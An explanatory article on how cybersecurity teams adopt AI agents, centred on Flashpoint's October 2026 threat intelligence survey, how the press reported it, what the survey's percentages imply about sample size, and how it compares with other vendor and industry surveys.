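# Are cyber defenders reluctant to use AI agents? Flashpoint's October 2026 survey and the evidence around it

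## What security teams do and what an AI agent changes

Security teams protect an organisation's computers, accounts and data from attack. Much of their daily work is sorting through alerts, the automatic notices that monitoring software raises when it detects a possible attack. The team decides which alerts matter and what to do about them. Vendors now sell AI agents for this work. An AI agent is a system built on a language model, the technology behind chatbots, that pursues a goal over several steps by choosing and using tools, for example to search logs or block an address.

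Defenders' willingness to use such agents made the news in October 2026, when the threat intelligence company Flashpoint reported that 25% of the teams it surveyed had them in production, meaning in daily use rather than on trial. Palmer (2026), in *Defenders Reluctant to Deploy Agentic AI as a Cybersecurity Tool*, applied the figures to cybersecurity teams in general, while Gibson (2026), in *Threat intelligence teams turn to agentic AI as cyberthreats accelerate*, applied them to threat intelligence teams. Threat intelligence teams do a different job from the people who answer alerts and would want different things from an agent.

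### The SOC and the threat intelligence team

A security operations centre, or SOC, is the team that detects, analyses and responds to security incidents in an organisation's systems, according to *11 Strategies of a World-Class Cybersecurity Operations Center*, a 2022 handbook from the American non-profit MITRE. Its central tool is usually a SIEM (security information and event management) platform, which collects logs of what happens on the organisation's machines and applies rules to pick out unusual activity. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (Ndichu, Ban and colleagues, 2026) describes three tiers of analyst. Tier 1 does the first sorting of alerts, tier 2 investigates incidents, and tier 3 hunts for hidden intruders and does forensic work.

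Most of this work is reactive. In *2026 SANS SOC Survey Insights* (Crowley, 2026), 86% of 444 respondents said their SOCs respond to alerts from security software on laptops, servers and similar machines, and 77% named reports from users, compared with 63% who named evidence from their own threat hunting.

A threat intelligence team collects and analyses information about attackers, their methods and their targets. *A SoK for SoCs* (Vasan, Benkraouda et al., 2026) follows one attack through this work. An employee opens a PDF attachment, a hidden script downloads malicious software, and the software contacts the attacker's server, finds a database with a known flaw and sends out gigabytes of data. The organisation's sensors record parts of the attack. Analysts then separate the attacker's addresses and files from ordinary activity, describe the attacker's behaviour in a shared vocabulary,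 remove whatever identifies the victim, and convert the result into a format that other organisations' software can read. A second organisation receives the package, tests whether its own defences would catch the same attack, and searches its systems for signs that the attacker is already inside. The 18 practitioners surveyed for the paper, in five organisations, described producing this intelligence as largely manual work.

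A SOC analyst's work typically ends with a decision about a live system, and an intelligence analyst's with a report, a warning or a list of addresses to watch for. An agent built for intelligence work can therefore be quite different from one built for a SOC. Palo Alto Networks' *Threat Intelligence in the Era of AI* (2026), a vendor's account of its own system, describes an agent that reads vulnerability feeds and public code repositories, extracts new attack techniques and sends researchers daily reports. It informs the people who check the company's defences and does not handle alerts on customers' networks.

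In practice, the teams overlap. MITRE lists threat intelligence among the functions of a SOC. SANS Institute's *91% of CISOs Value Cyber Threat Intelligence* (2026), a summary of a survey of 401 professionals, reports that most formal threat intelligence teams have fewer than four full-time employees and that security operations was the most common use of their work, at 71%. In a small organisation, the same person may well write intelligence reports and answer alerts.

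### One alert from start to finish

Suppose an accountant at a Norwegian firm has only ever logged in from Norway, and one night her account logs in from Brazil.

According to Microsoft's *Anomaly detection policies in Defender for Cloud Apps*, the company's detection engine stores the locations a user has worked from and raises an alert when activity comes from a place the user has never visited, or has not visited recently. The alert carries little explanation. The accountant may be on holiday, she may be using a VPN, which relays traffic through a distant server so that it seems to come from there, or somebody in Brazil may have her password.

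An analyst now has to find out which. This is triage, which means deciding which alerts are real, which matter most and which can be closed. Microsoft's *How To* guide to investigating risky logins lists checks such as whether she normally uses this application, whether the company has registered the device and whether the network address belongs to the company's own VPN. A database of staff travel also helps, if the company maintains one. The analyst then looks at what the account did next. A large download from a new location strongly suggests a break-in, as does a new rule that forwards her mail elsewhere. The analyst can also ask her, preferably by phone, because an intruder who controls the account may be answering her messages.

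If she is in Brazil, or the address is the VPN's, the analyst marks the login as safe and closes the alert. If she is at home in bed, the analyst moves to containment, which means limiting the attack. The analyst resets her password, blocks the account if the intruder could reset the password again, and ends all open sessions to log everyone out.

Judgement takes up little of an analyst's time. *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (Banstola, Irving and colleagues, 2026) reports on a 14-month field study in the SOC of a large university, where two of the researchers worked shifts as tier 1 analysts. A typical alert there concerned a machine on the campus network that had contacted a suspicious outside address. The analyst looked up the address in reputation services, searched the logs for the internal machine, traced that machine's temporary address to a piece of hardware, and then traced the hardware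 to a person. These systems weren't connected, so analysts spent much of a shift copying values from one browser tab to the next and waiting.

### Three ways to automate the same login

The firm could write a rule in a SOAR platform (security orchestration, automation and response), which runs playbooks, sets of actions that staff define in advance for a given kind of event. In the accountant's case, a playbook might block any account that logs in from a country where the firm has no staff, then open a ticket. It would run within seconds at any hour, which no analyst can match. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Implementing SIEM and SOAR platforms* (2025) lists quarantining a system, blocking network traffic and revoking credentials among the actions playbooks can take, so fixed automation already has considerable power in some organisations.

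A playbook can fail in situations its author did not plan for. Microsoft gives the example of a senior executive on holiday who has to approve a large last-minute order but cannot, because a rule has locked them out of the ordering application for being in an unusual country. Microsoft's remedy is a more elaborate playbook that fetches further information about the alert. That works, but a person has to foresee each complication and write a branch for it.

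A chat assistant handles unforeseen cases better because it accepts questions in ordinary language and can interpret material that no rule mentions. Microsoft's security assistant, Copilot, writes a summary of why a user's risk level rose and how to respond. The analyst handling the accountant's login could paste in an unfamiliar log entry and ask what it means, or ask for a draft of the closing note. The analyst still has to decide what to look up, find it, and add it to the chat.

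An agent takes over the work of looking things up. Banstola and colleagues built one that starts from a ticket number, works out what information is missing, and calls a tool to get it, repeating this until it has enough to write a report. Given the accountant's login, such an agent might begin with her login history and find that the device is new. It might then check the network address and find that it belongs to a company that rents out servers. That could lead it to search her mailbox settings, where it finds a forwarding rule created ten minutes after the login. If the address had belonged to the firm's VPN, the agent could have stopped at the second step. A playbook could perform the same lookups, but only along a path that someone had laid out beforehand, whereas the agent chooses each step based on what it has found.

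The designers limit this freedom. The university's agent can call only a fixed list of read-only functions, so it can retrieve a ticket or search a log but cannot change anything in the SOC's systems or lock anyone out. Banstola and colleagues conclude that a failed run results in "a wasted investigation", but a wrong report can also mislead the analyst who reads it.

The word "agent" also covers systems with much less freedom than this. *A Survey of Agentic AI and Cybersecurity* (2026) presents a prototype that places a rule-based sorter alongside a language model, which decides whether to escalate or close each alert and gives its reasons. The surrounding steps follow a set order, so the prototype is closer to a playbook with a language model inside it than to the university's system. It can be hard to tell which kind of system a commercial product is. Banstola and colleagues found little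 documentation beyond marketing material on how vendors' agents operate.

### Sorting tasks by authority

An AI agent's autonomy is separate from its authority to make changes. *CAI Fluency* (2025) grades cybersecurity tools by how much they do without a person, from level 0, where people do everything by hand, to level 5, a theoretical state of full independence. Level 3 is automated triage within defined limits. The scale doesn't cover what a tool has the power to change. An agent may investigate entirely by itself without being able to change anything. Even a crude playbook without AI can take a server offline.

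The second measure is more useful for judging how much is at stake. The tasks below are ordered roughly from least authority to most.

| Task | Power the agent needs | Undoing a mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieving information | Reading logs and records | Nothing to undo, unless data leaks |
| Ranking alerts | Reordering the queue | Easy, though a real attack may have waited |
| Drafting reports | Writing text for a person to review | Easy until the report goes out |
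| Closing alerts | Taking alerts out of the queue | Easy to reopen, if somebody notices |
| Blocking addresses | Changing the filters on network traffic | Easy to lift; legitimate traffic fails meanwhile |
| Disabling accounts | Changing who can log in | Easy to restore; the user loses working time |
| Disconnecting machines | Cutting a machine off from the network | Reconnecting may be quick; the services that depend on it may recover slowly |

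Closing alerts is hard to place in this order because mistakes can easily go unnoticed. It looks safer than disabling an account, since it disturbs nobody and can be reversed with one click. But an accountant who is locked out will call the help desk within minutes, while a wrongly closed alert prompts no such call. Reports shared outside the organisation have a similar problem. Vasan and colleagues point out that a wrongly extracted indicator, such as a harmless address listed as an attacker's, causes false alarms at every organisation that receives it, and that careless redaction exposes the victim.

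An agent's authority also depends on its team. MITRE advises that a SOC should have a charter, signed by executives, that sets out what it may do. A threat intelligence team outside the SOC may have no right to disable accounts, and then neither does its agent. Palmer reports that the organisations using or piloting agents in Flashpoint's survey gave them work in several rows of the table, from retrieving information and ranking alerts to blocking addresses, so a team that says it uses agents could mean any of these.

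### Errors and human approval

A false positive is a harmless event flagged as an attack, as when the accountant really was on holiday. A false negative is a real attack that is missed or judged harmless, as when the thief logged in through a Norwegian server and either no alert appeared or somebody closed it. Microsoft has a separate label for activity that is suspicious but authorised, such as a staged break-in that an organisation commissions to test its defences. Teams that count such cases differently will report different error rates for the same tool.

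Reducing one of these two errors increases the other. Sensitive rules catch more attacks but overwhelm analysts with harmless alerts, and the Australian Signals Directorate warns that tired analysts then miss real incidents or respond late. Rules that are too lax produce few alerts and give the team false reassurance. Most alerts are harmless either way, which strongly affects how often an agent's alarms will be right.

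Human approval means that a person must confirm an agent's proposed action before it takes effect. With the accountant's login, the agent would gather the evidence and propose disabling the account, and an analyst would approve or refuse. If she is logging in from holiday, the analyst can avoid locking her out by checking her travel. If the account is stolen and the agent closes the alert, approval doesn't help unless closing alerts also requires it, in which case a person must again look at every alert. Approval also takes time, and a thief keeps access to the account until an analyst responds.

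Verifying an agent's work also takes effort. Banstola and colleagues note that if it takes more effort than doing the work by hand, the automation has no purpose. Their system shows the analyst each lookup and its raw result as the investigation runs, so anyone who doubts a sentence in the draft can see which query produced it.

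## What Flashpoint's survey found and how much it can show

Flashpoint, which sells information about criminals, stolen passwords and software flaws to businesses and governments, published *The Enterprise Threat Intelligence Report: 2026* on 13 October 2026. The report describes how the teams that work with such information are planning for 2027. Agentic AI is one of its topics, along with budgets, everyday complaints and the threats that teams want to cover better.

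### The findings

Of the teams surveyed, 25% had agentic AI in production, 20% were piloting it, 35% planned to adopt it within 12 to 24 months and 20% had no plans. The shares total 100%, so each team presumably gave one answer. A team with one agent in daily use and another on trial would then count once, probably under production.

Besides earlier examples such as ranking alerts and blocking addresses, Palmer lists monitoring suspicious traffic and updating blacklists, which are lists of addresses a network blocks. Some organisations also let AI take automated action that directly affects security operations, although many are wary of giving an agent that much authority. Palmer's article gives no percentages for these tasks, so blocking addresses could be common among the 45% who use or pilot agents, or limited to one or two teams.

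Several of these tasks are also unusual for a threat intelligence team, since a SOC normally blocks addresses and watches traffic. The respondents may work on small teams that do both jobs, or they may have answered for their employer's whole security department.

According to Gibson, 65% of respondents named alert noise and false positives as a difficulty, 55% a shortage of analyst time and 50% poor integration between products. An agent that gathers evidence from unconnected systems ought to help with all three, so the demand for one seems real. But these alerts may not be quite the kind that a SOC handles. Flashpoint sends customers alerts based on material from criminal forums and similar sources, and threat intelligence teams that complain of noise may mean those.

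Respondents' conditions for buying an agent were practical. Gibson reports that 55% wanted demonstrable time savings or a way to extend what their analysts can cover, and 35% wanted a proof of concept or pilot first. If respondents could give only one answer, these two conditions account for 90% of respondents. Nearly half did not ask for time savings even if they could give several answers, which would be odd given how many are short of time.

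Neither article gives figures for the barriers. Gibson names unproven value and unpredictable costs as among the most common. Palmer adds wrong decisions, data leakage, regulatory requirements, the level of control an agent should have, and auditability, meaning whether someone can later reconstruct what an agent did and why. He quotes one respondent: "An agent that's confidently wrong is worse than one that's slow." This fits the earlier point that a mistaken report can mislead the analyst who reads it, but it is one person's view, and the coverage doesn't show how many others share it.

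Half of respondents expected their budgets to rise over the next 12 months: 35% expected a rise of roughly 10% or more and 15% a smaller one. Another 40% expected spending to stay about the same, and nobody expected a cut. The other 10% are unaccounted for and perhaps did not know. Gibson reports that the extra money supports coverage of AI-related threats, more intelligence feeds and the general development of threat intelligence programmes. Coverage of AI-related threats was the top priority for new investment, and respondents mentioned detecting deepfakes and keeping up with attackers who use AI to exploit software flaws faster.

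Both articles carry the same comments from Josh Lefkowitz, Flashpoint's chief executive, so the journalists probably worked from the same press material. If they did, their agreement on a figure does not independently confirm it.

### "Reluctant", "turning to" or "almost half"

Coverage of the survey differs more in its headlines than in its figures. In Infosecurity Magazine, Palmer calls defenders reluctant in his headline and applies this to the majority of cybersecurity teams in his article. Gibson writes in an IT-Online headline that threat intelligence teams are turning to agentic AI. Sandle (2026), in the Digital Journal article *Can businesses trust autonomous AI to defend them from cyber threats?*, reports that almost half of the organisations are using or piloting agents, and adds that security leaders appear reluctant to give machines unrestricted autonomy.

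Much of the disagreement is about how to count the 20% of teams that are running a pilot. Grouping them with the teams that have not deployed agents gives 75%, which suggests caution, while grouping them with the users gives 45%, which suggests uptake. Gibson's "turn to" describes a change over time, which Flashpoint could show only if it had asked the same question in an earlier year. Neither Gibson nor Palmer reports an earlier result. The 35% figure for teams with plans shows what they intend, and some of those plans will probably slip.

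Reluctance usually means unwillingness to do something that one could do. In the survey, 80% of teams were using agents, testing them or planning to adopt them. A team running a pilot is hardly reluctant, since software that can block network traffic should be tested before anyone relies on it. Only the 20% with no plans gave an answer that clearly suggests reluctance, and even they may have had other reasons. A team of two may have no work that justifies an agent, or its employer may forbid outside AI services.

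That 80% includes the 35% of teams that, in Gibson's account, "plan adoption" within 12 to 24 months. Palmer describes the same 35% as examining the potential of adoption in that period, which could include teams that have set aside no money and only intend to look into agents by late 2028. If Palmer's version is closer to what the questionnaire offered, then 55% of teams had no agent, no pilot and no firm intention to get one, and "reluctant" would be easier to defend. The exact wording of the question would settle which version is closer.

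The word fits better when it refers to how much authority defenders give agents, as in Sandle's description. A team may gladly let an agent search logs but refuse to let it disable accounts. The adoption figures can't measure this because they count every agent in production, whatever its authority. Palmer reports the wariness but doesn't say how widespread it is.

Security teams may also lack an agent for reasons that have little to do with distrust. In *AI is now accelerating cyber threats faster than security teams can absorb* (2026), Sandle describes enterprise security's problem as one of capacity as much as technology. A pilot needs analysts to set it up and check its results, and 55% of Flashpoint's respondents were already short of analyst time. The teams with the most to gain may therefore be the least able to run a trial. Cost could have a similar effect. Many AI services charge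 by the amount of text they process, which can be hard to predict when an agent chooses its own steps. A manager who thinks highly of the product might well postpone buying it because the bill is uncertain.

Palmer attributes the reluctance to doubts about effectiveness. That may be right for some teams, but without percentages for each barrier, nobody can tell whether doubts about an agent's judgement outweigh concerns about its price.

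### Where the coverage went beyond the data

The most consequential stretch is Palmer's application of the figure to cybersecurity teams in general, rather than just threat intelligence teams. An organisation that used agents to triage alerts in its SOC but had none in its threat intelligence team would count as a non-user on Gibson's wording and a user on Palmer's. The figure is therefore a poor guide to SOCs, where most of the products described earlier would be used.

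Palmer also writes that three quarters of security teams have yet to fully investigate deploying AI tools. That 75% is every team without an agent in production, including those running pilots, and running a pilot is how a team investigates. Gibson instead overstates how many teams are evaluating agents. She describes the same 75% as "still evaluating" where agentic AI can deliver value, but that figure includes the 20% with no plans, a group her article never mentions. At most, 55% of teams could be evaluating agents in preparation for adopting them (the 20% with pilots and the 35% with plans).

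The description attached to Palmer's article omits the word "agentic" and states that only 25% of security teams have actively deployed AI. A team whose analysts use a chat assistant every day has deployed AI, even if it has no agent. Search engines and social networks often display an article's description beneath its headline, and many people will see only those two things.

Palmer's report overstates the budget figures too. It says over half of respondents expect a significant increase to help them investigate agentic AI, but the numbers he gives add up to exactly half, or 35% if only rises above 10% count as significant. Gibson's list of what the money is for doesn't include agents. Lefkowitz may be right that security leaders are ready to invest in agentic AI, but a general rise in threat intelligence spending is weak evidence for it, and teams' plans to adopt agents are better evidence.

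### How many teams answered?

Neither Palmer nor Gibson says how many people responded, how Flashpoint recruited them, which countries and industries they work in, or how the questions were worded. Flashpoint's full report may contain these details. Other vendors in this market publish such details. The Threat Intelligence Benchmark that Forrester Consulting ran for Google Cloud names its sponsor and describes a sample of more than 1,500 IT and security leaders in eight countries and 12 industries. Recorded Future's *2025 State of Threat Intelligence* (2025) has a methodology section.

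Every percentage is a multiple of five, which is a clue about the sample. In a survey of several hundred people, only about one in five percentages rounded to the nearest whole number should be a multiple of five. The coverage contains eleven separate figures, leaving aside the zero for budget cuts and one of the four adoption shares, which the other three determine. If each had an independent one-in-five chance, the odds of all eleven being multiples of five would be about one in 49 million. Survey answers are not fully independent, so this figure is rough, but chance clearly does not explain the pattern.

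Flashpoint may have had 20 respondents. Each would then account for 5%, so every result would be a multiple of five. The 25% in production would be five teams, the 35% with plans would be seven, and the missing 10% in the budget answers would be two people. The list of tasks would describe the work of nine teams at most.

A survey of 40 or 60 people could also produce eleven figures that are all multiples of five, but this is less likely. With 40 respondents, each person counts for 2.5%, so a figure is a multiple of five only when an even number of people choose that answer. The chance of this happening for all eleven figures is about one in 2,000.

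Flashpoint may instead have rounded its results to the nearest 5% to make them easier to read, in which case the sample could be any size. The adoption shares add up to exactly 100%, as they must with 20 respondents, but four shares rounded separately would also do so about two times in three, so the total barely helps to decide between the explanations. The figure of 20 is inferred from the percentages, and the report's methodology could show that it is wrong.

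### How precise the 25% is

The sample size matters a great deal for what the survey can show. Suppose that Flashpoint had drawn its respondents at random from all threat intelligence teams. A 95% confidence interval would then give a range of plausible values for the share of all such teams with agents in production. If somebody repeated the survey many times and calculated the range each time, about 95% of those ranges would contain the true share. The Wilson interval is a way of calculating the range that works reasonably well for small samples. With p for the share observed, n for the number of respondents and z = 1.96 for a 95% interval, the formulas are:

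centre = (p + z²/2n) / (1 + z²/n)

half-width = z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²) / (1 + z²/n)

With 20 respondents and p = 0.25, the centre is 0.290 and the half-width is 0.178, so the interval runs from about 11% to 47%. The centre is above 25% because the method shifts small-sample results towards 50%. The same calculation gives the following ranges for other results and sample sizes.

| Result in the survey | 20 respondents | 100 respondents | 400 respondents |
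|---|---|---|---|
| In production: 25% | 11% to 47% | 18% to 34% | 21% to 29% |
| In production or piloting: 45% | 26% to 66% | 36% to 55% | 40% to 50% |
| No plans: 20% | 8% to 42% | 13% to 29% | 16% to 24% |
| Expecting a budget cut: 0% | 0% to 16% | 0% to 4% | 0% to 1% |

Even with 20 respondents, the survey supports the finding that fewer than half of teams had agents in production, since the upper end of the range is 47%. Teams with no plans are also likely a minority. "Almost half" is much less certain, because with 20 respondents the true share of teams using or piloting agents could be anywhere from about a quarter to about two thirds. The survey also couldn't establish that users outnumber teams with no plans, since the difference would be five teams against four. And "none expect a cut" would be compatible with roughly one team in six expecting one.

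These ranges cover only chance variation in who was sampled, and they assume a random sample, which is rare in surveys of this kind. Flashpoint may have asked its own customers, people on its mailing list or members of a commercial research panel. Its customers already pay for an intelligence platform, so they probably have more money for agents than the average team. They also hear regularly from a company that advises caution about AI, which might make them slower to adopt it. A larger sample would not correct either bias, so even a survey of 400 customers would give a precise figure only for Flashpoint's customers.

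The loose use of "agent" described earlier also makes the results less certain. Playbooks without any AI can already block addresses, so some respondents may have counted ordinary automation as an agent. Others may have overlooked an agent built into a product they bought for another purpose. Gibson also refers to the respondents as practitioners in one place and as threat intelligence leaders in another. The difference matters because a head of department will know more about the budget, while analysts are more likely to know what the tools do.

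### Flashpoint's interest in the answer

Flashpoint earns money from the decisions the survey asks about. Its website promotes a platform that combines collected data, human analysts and AI. The site promises that the platform will reduce noise and advertises a 482% return on the customer's investment in six months. Flashpoint's *Product Updates* show that the company introduced AI alert summaries in January 2026, which it presented as a way to reduce alert fatigue. In June it introduced an MCP server, a standard connector that lets AI systems query outside data or use outside tools.

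The leading complaints in the survey closely match this catalogue. Flashpoint offers its summaries for alert noise. It addresses the shortage of analyst time with managed services, in which its staff curate alerts and write tailored reports. It also sells connections to the SIEM and SOAR platforms described earlier, which address poor integration. Flashpoint publishes research on AI-related threats too, the top priority for new spending. These concerns are all common in security work, and the respondents may have raised them unprompted. But if the questionnaire gave them a list of complaints to tick, Flashpoint chose the list, and a complaint it left out could not come first.

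The interpretation also matches what the company was already telling customers. Lefkowitz said that security leaders "aren't swayed by the hype" about agentic AI, hold it to a high bar, and want to know where human judgement must remain. In Flashpoint's predictions for 2026, he had warned against handing intelligence judgements to AI and called for a defence that is "human-led and AI-scaled". Flashpoint's *AI Trust and the Future of Threat Intelligence* recommends that people review AI output and that buyers look at more than how much a system can automate. Another Flashpoint article argues that AI should support human expertise and leave critical judgements to analysts. Perhaps the company holds this position because its customers do, but the survey questions may also have led respondents towards it. Even enthusiastic buyers will name a condition when asked what they would need to see before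 investing in an agent, and a report can then present these conditions as scrutiny.

The low adoption figure is harder to explain by self-interest. Flashpoint sells AI features and a connector that customers' own AI systems can use, so it would normally want customers to believe that their competitors already have agents. Reporting 60% in production would serve that purpose much better than 25%. Flashpoint also reported that a fifth of teams had no plans for agents, which is discouraging for anyone selling AI tools.

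Still, a low figure could be useful to a company that also sells the work of human analysts. A customer who reads that most teams have not deployed agents has less reason to replace Flashpoint's analysts with a competitor's agent. This isn't evidence that Flashpoint adjusted the number, and its commercial interest could have pushed the result either way, so that interest gives no reason to revise the 25% up or down. It is a better reason to be careful with the language Flashpoint chose to describe the number, such as the "high bar" that teams are supposedly setting.

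## What other surveys of defenders report

Estimates of how many defenders use AI agents range from 5% or less to 67%, with Flashpoint's 25% in between. The highest comes from *The State of AI Cybersecurity 2026* (2026), a survey of more than 1,500 people in 14 countries by Darktrace, which sells AI-based defences. The lowest comes from the research firm Gartner, as reported in Dropzone AI's *Our Take on the 2026 Gartner Hype Cycle for Security Operations* (2026).

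Gartner itself had published a much higher figure a year earlier. In a Gartner survey quoted in MSSP Alert's *Hype Cycle for Security Operations, 2025* (2025), 42% of cybersecurity leaders were piloting or using agents to detect and respond to threats. *Cybersecurity Leaders Investing in AI Agentic Defense to Combat Escalating AI-Enabled Threats* (2026), from the consulting firm EY, reports which tasks security executives said agents largely run. The training company SANS ran two surveys about AI in general, the SOC survey that Crowley wrote up and the one in Bromiley's *2026 SANS AI Survey Insights* (2026). Kohgadai's *State of AI in the SOC 2026* (2026) gives survey results from Prophet Security, which sells an AI analyst for SOCs.

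In the table, quotation marks show the original wording of a question.

| Survey | Sponsor | Respondents | Date | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gartner's, quoted by MSSP Alert | Gartner | Cybersecurity leaders | 2025 | Whether they pilot or use AI agents for threat detection and response | 42% did; another 46% planned to within a year |
| Darktrace | Darktrace | Over 1,500 executives, IT managers and security staff | Published by April 2026 | "Which types of AI are currently being used in your organization's cybersecurity stack?" | Agentic AI: 67% in use, 26% not in use, 7% unsure |
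| EY | EY | 500 senior security leaders at large companies | Published April 2026 | Which areas agentic AI largely runs | Detecting advanced, persistent attackers: 30% now, 62% expected in two years |
| Crowley | Horizon3.ai | 444 SOC and security staff | Published June 2026 | "Is AI/ML a defined part of your SOC operations?" | 36% yes; 43% use it outside any defined workflow |
| Bromiley | Backslash Security | 536 people whose organisations use AI or plan to | Published July 2026 | "How would you characterize your AI deployment maturity?" | Among the 78% using AI for security: 27% mature production, 7% fully autonomous |
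| Kohgadai | Prophet Security | 250 security leaders and practitioners | Published August 2026 | Whether they run AI in their SOC | 40% run it, 56% are evaluating or piloting it, 4% have no plans |

### What respondents count as an agent

Gartner's two figures differ partly because Gartner defines an agent more strictly than most buyers do. Dropzone AI reports that in June 2026 Gartner put "AI SOC agents" at 1% to 5% of their potential market and AI assistants at 20% to 50%. Gartner counts only stand-alone systems that work across all of a team's security tools as agents, and it classes many features that vendors call agents as assistants built into a single product. The leaders who answered Gartner's 2025 survey may well have used the vendors' labels, and the 42% also includes pilots.

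Darktrace let respondents decide what counted as agentic AI, apart from hinting that it might serve "autonomous security operations". Their other answers suggest that many were guessing. On the same list, 42% said their security products used generative adversarial networks, in which two neural networks train against each other, typically to produce realistic images or data. Few customers could know that about a product they had bought. Darktrace warns that some respondents may have confused the types of AI, and notes that executives and managers reported above-average use of every type. Its 67% figure is best read as the share of respondents who believe they have agentic AI.

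Questions about AI in general produce higher figures still. The 79% of SOCs that use AI in Crowley's survey include the 43% where it isn't part of a defined workflow, so a SOC counts if an analyst pastes log entries into a chatbot. The remaining 21% said that their SOC prohibits such tools or that they didn't know. None of the four answers fit a SOC that allows AI but doesn't use it, which may have raised the 79% figure slightly.

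Stricter question wording again produces a lower figure. ISC2 (2025), a membership body that certifies security professionals, surveyed 436 of them, and 30% said their teams had integrated "AI security tools" into operations. That category was very broad, covering AI-enabled products, generative AI and agents, yet the result is close to the 36% of Crowley's respondents with AI in a defined workflow.

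The phrase "fully autonomous" probably deters people too. Gartner (2025) surveyed 360 managers of business software and found that only 15% were considering, piloting or deploying fully autonomous agents, which it defined in its question as needing no human oversight. These managers are not defenders, and many of them might have accepted an agent that asks for approval.

### Plans and pilots

Kohgadai's results could support a headline that 96% of security teams are embracing AI or one that 60% have yet to deploy it, because 56% are evaluating or piloting it. "Evaluating" may mean no more than a few sales calls. EY's results can also be read both ways. According to Channel Dive, 30% of EY's respondents said that agents largely run the detection of advanced attackers, but two thirds were still testing AI products.

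Respondents' plans to adopt agents deserve more scepticism than the pilots they report. In Crowley's survey, 24% of respondents had a cloud-based SOC and 34% expected to have one within 12 months. In each of the past three years, more respondents expected to move to the cloud than did. Crowley blames the shortfall on unresolved questions about staffing, connections to older systems and where data may legally be kept. These questions could also delay the agents that Flashpoint's respondents plan to adopt.

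Gartner's 2025 respondents were at least as optimistic. If they had all carried out their plans, 88% of organisations would have been piloting or using agents for threat detection and response by 2026. That figure is hard to reconcile with Gartner's estimate of 1% to 5% for that year, even allowing for the estimate's narrow definition.

### Threat intelligence compared with the SOC

The SANS survey of threat intelligence teams covers the population closest to Flashpoint's. SANS (2026) reports that 45% of organisations use AI in their threat intelligence programmes, mainly to summarise data and write reports, and that a person stays involved. That share is far below the 79% for SOCs, which suggests that AI use depends heavily on the kind of team.

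Flashpoint also reported 45%, but for teams using or piloting agents, which makes its results look rather high. If 45% of threat intelligence programmes use AI of any kind and 25% have an agent in production, then more than half of the programmes with AI have an agent in production. That is surprising when the main uses are summaries and reports. Adoption may have grown between May, when SANS published, and October, or an unrepresentative sample or a loose reading of "agent" may have raised Flashpoint's figure. The comparison gives no reason to think that Flashpoint underestimated adoption.

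### Executives and analysts

Senior people tend to report more autonomous AI than the staff who work with it. In Darktrace's survey, 18% of chief information security officers (CISOs), the executives in charge of security, said AI in their SOC could act independently, compared with 9% of threat analysts. Only 5% of CISOs said it could only recommend actions, compared with 27% of analysts. Darktrace suspects that the practitioners have the more realistic view.

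Bromiley found a similar gap over governance. Asked the same question, half of leaders and 36% of practitioners reported a formal programme for managing AI risk. In both surveys the executives and the staff may work for different organisations, and larger companies may have more of what the surveys asked about, so these gaps don't prove that executives are mistaken. Bromiley's two groups did agree on whether their organisation was using AI for security, with 76% of leaders and 78% of practitioners saying it was.

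EY interviewed only senior leaders, which may help to explain its high figures. In the World Economic Forum's *Global Cybersecurity Outlook 2026* (2026), 544 of the 804 qualified respondents were chief executives, CISOs or other top officers. A survey made up mostly of executives is better evidence of what senior leaders believe than of what analysts do.

### What the sponsors sell

A sponsor's effect is easiest to see when surveys ask whether AI helps. The research firm Omdia surveyed 500 security professionals for the security vendor Rapid7, whose *AI is Working in the SOC* (2026) reports that 97% had seen positive outcomes. A survey of about 200 SOCs for SOC-CMM, a scheme for assessing how mature a SOC is, was much less positive. According to The Hacker News (2026), 10% said AI had delivered excellent value, 19% good value, and 71% some value or none.

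Both results could be true of the same teams, because a SOC that gets "some value" from AI has also had a positive outcome. Whether the results look favorable can therefore depend on the answer scale a survey uses.

Sponsors also influence how the results are explained. Conifers, which sells a platform that connects AI tools, wrote the Hacker News article. The article attributes the disappointing results to tools that don't share information with one another. It says that the satisfied 10% have connected theirs, but gives no figures comparing the two groups. In Kohgadai's report, 72% of organisations using AI had tried to build their own tools, and 46% of those had dropped or replaced them or never put them into production. This is a useful warning, but the company behind the report benefits from it because it sells an alternative to building tools in-house.

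The training bodies also have a commercial interest in the results. SANS sells courses and ISC2 sells certifications, so both benefit when a survey shows that human skill still matters. Bromiley's SANS report discloses that he also works for Prophet Security. Crowley's survey is easier to check than most because SANS promised to release the anonymised responses for others to analyse.

### Worry about other departments' agents

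Darktrace's most quoted result is that 92% of security professionals worry about what AI agents "across the workforce" could mean for their organisation's security. These are the agents that sales, finance or engineering staff bring in, often with broad access to company data, and that the security team then has to protect and supervise. A version of the findings republished by the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, has a headline that mentions only concern about AI agents, without specifying their use across the workforce.

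Someone can worry about those agents and still welcome one in the SOC. Of Darktrace's respondents, 92% were concerned and 67% reported agentic AI in their own defences, so at least 59% must have been in both groups. Darktrace also found that 96% thought AI could significantly improve the speed and efficiency of their work. The 92% figure is therefore almost no evidence of reluctance to use agents for defence.

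A Palo Alto Networks survey from November 2026 can be misread in the same way. Pogorelec (2026), in *40% of organizations struggle to retrace AI agents’ actions*, reports that 40% of organisations have been unable to reconstruct what an agent did, rising to 46% in finance. These agents write and release software. Part of the difficulty is that 53% of engineers log an agent's actions under their own identity, so investigators can't tell who did what. A SOC could avoid that problem by giving its agent a separate account. The finding is still relevant to defenders, some of whom raised auditability in Flashpoint's survey, but it doesn't measure how often defensive agents' actions can't be reconstructed.

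ISC2 (2026) provides more direct evidence of doubt about defensive AI. It surveyed 856 security professionals who use AI in their own work, and their top concerns were relying on it too much (62%) and undetected errors spreading across systems (61%).

### Most teams keep a person in charge

Nearly every survey that asks how much authority defenders give AI finds limits on it. In Darktrace's survey, 70% of respondents said AI in their SOC could act only with human approval, 13% said it could only recommend, and 14% said it could act independently. None of Kohgadai's respondents gave AI full autonomy. Among the AI users in Bromiley's survey, 7% described their deployment as fully autonomous, meaning it ran with very little oversight.

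It is less clear how many teams let AI do anything without approval. Kohgadai separated actions by risk and found that 30% let AI carry out low-risk actions by itself, and another 13% also allowed medium-risk ones. The total of 43% is about three times Darktrace's 14%. Darktrace's survey had no option for a team that lets an agent block a suspicious address but requires approval before it disables an account, so such a team could reasonably have picked the answer about human approval.

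Many teams also keep control over closing alerts, the step where mistakes are easiest to overlook. Kohgadai reports that 57% require a person to review every verdict before an alert is closed.

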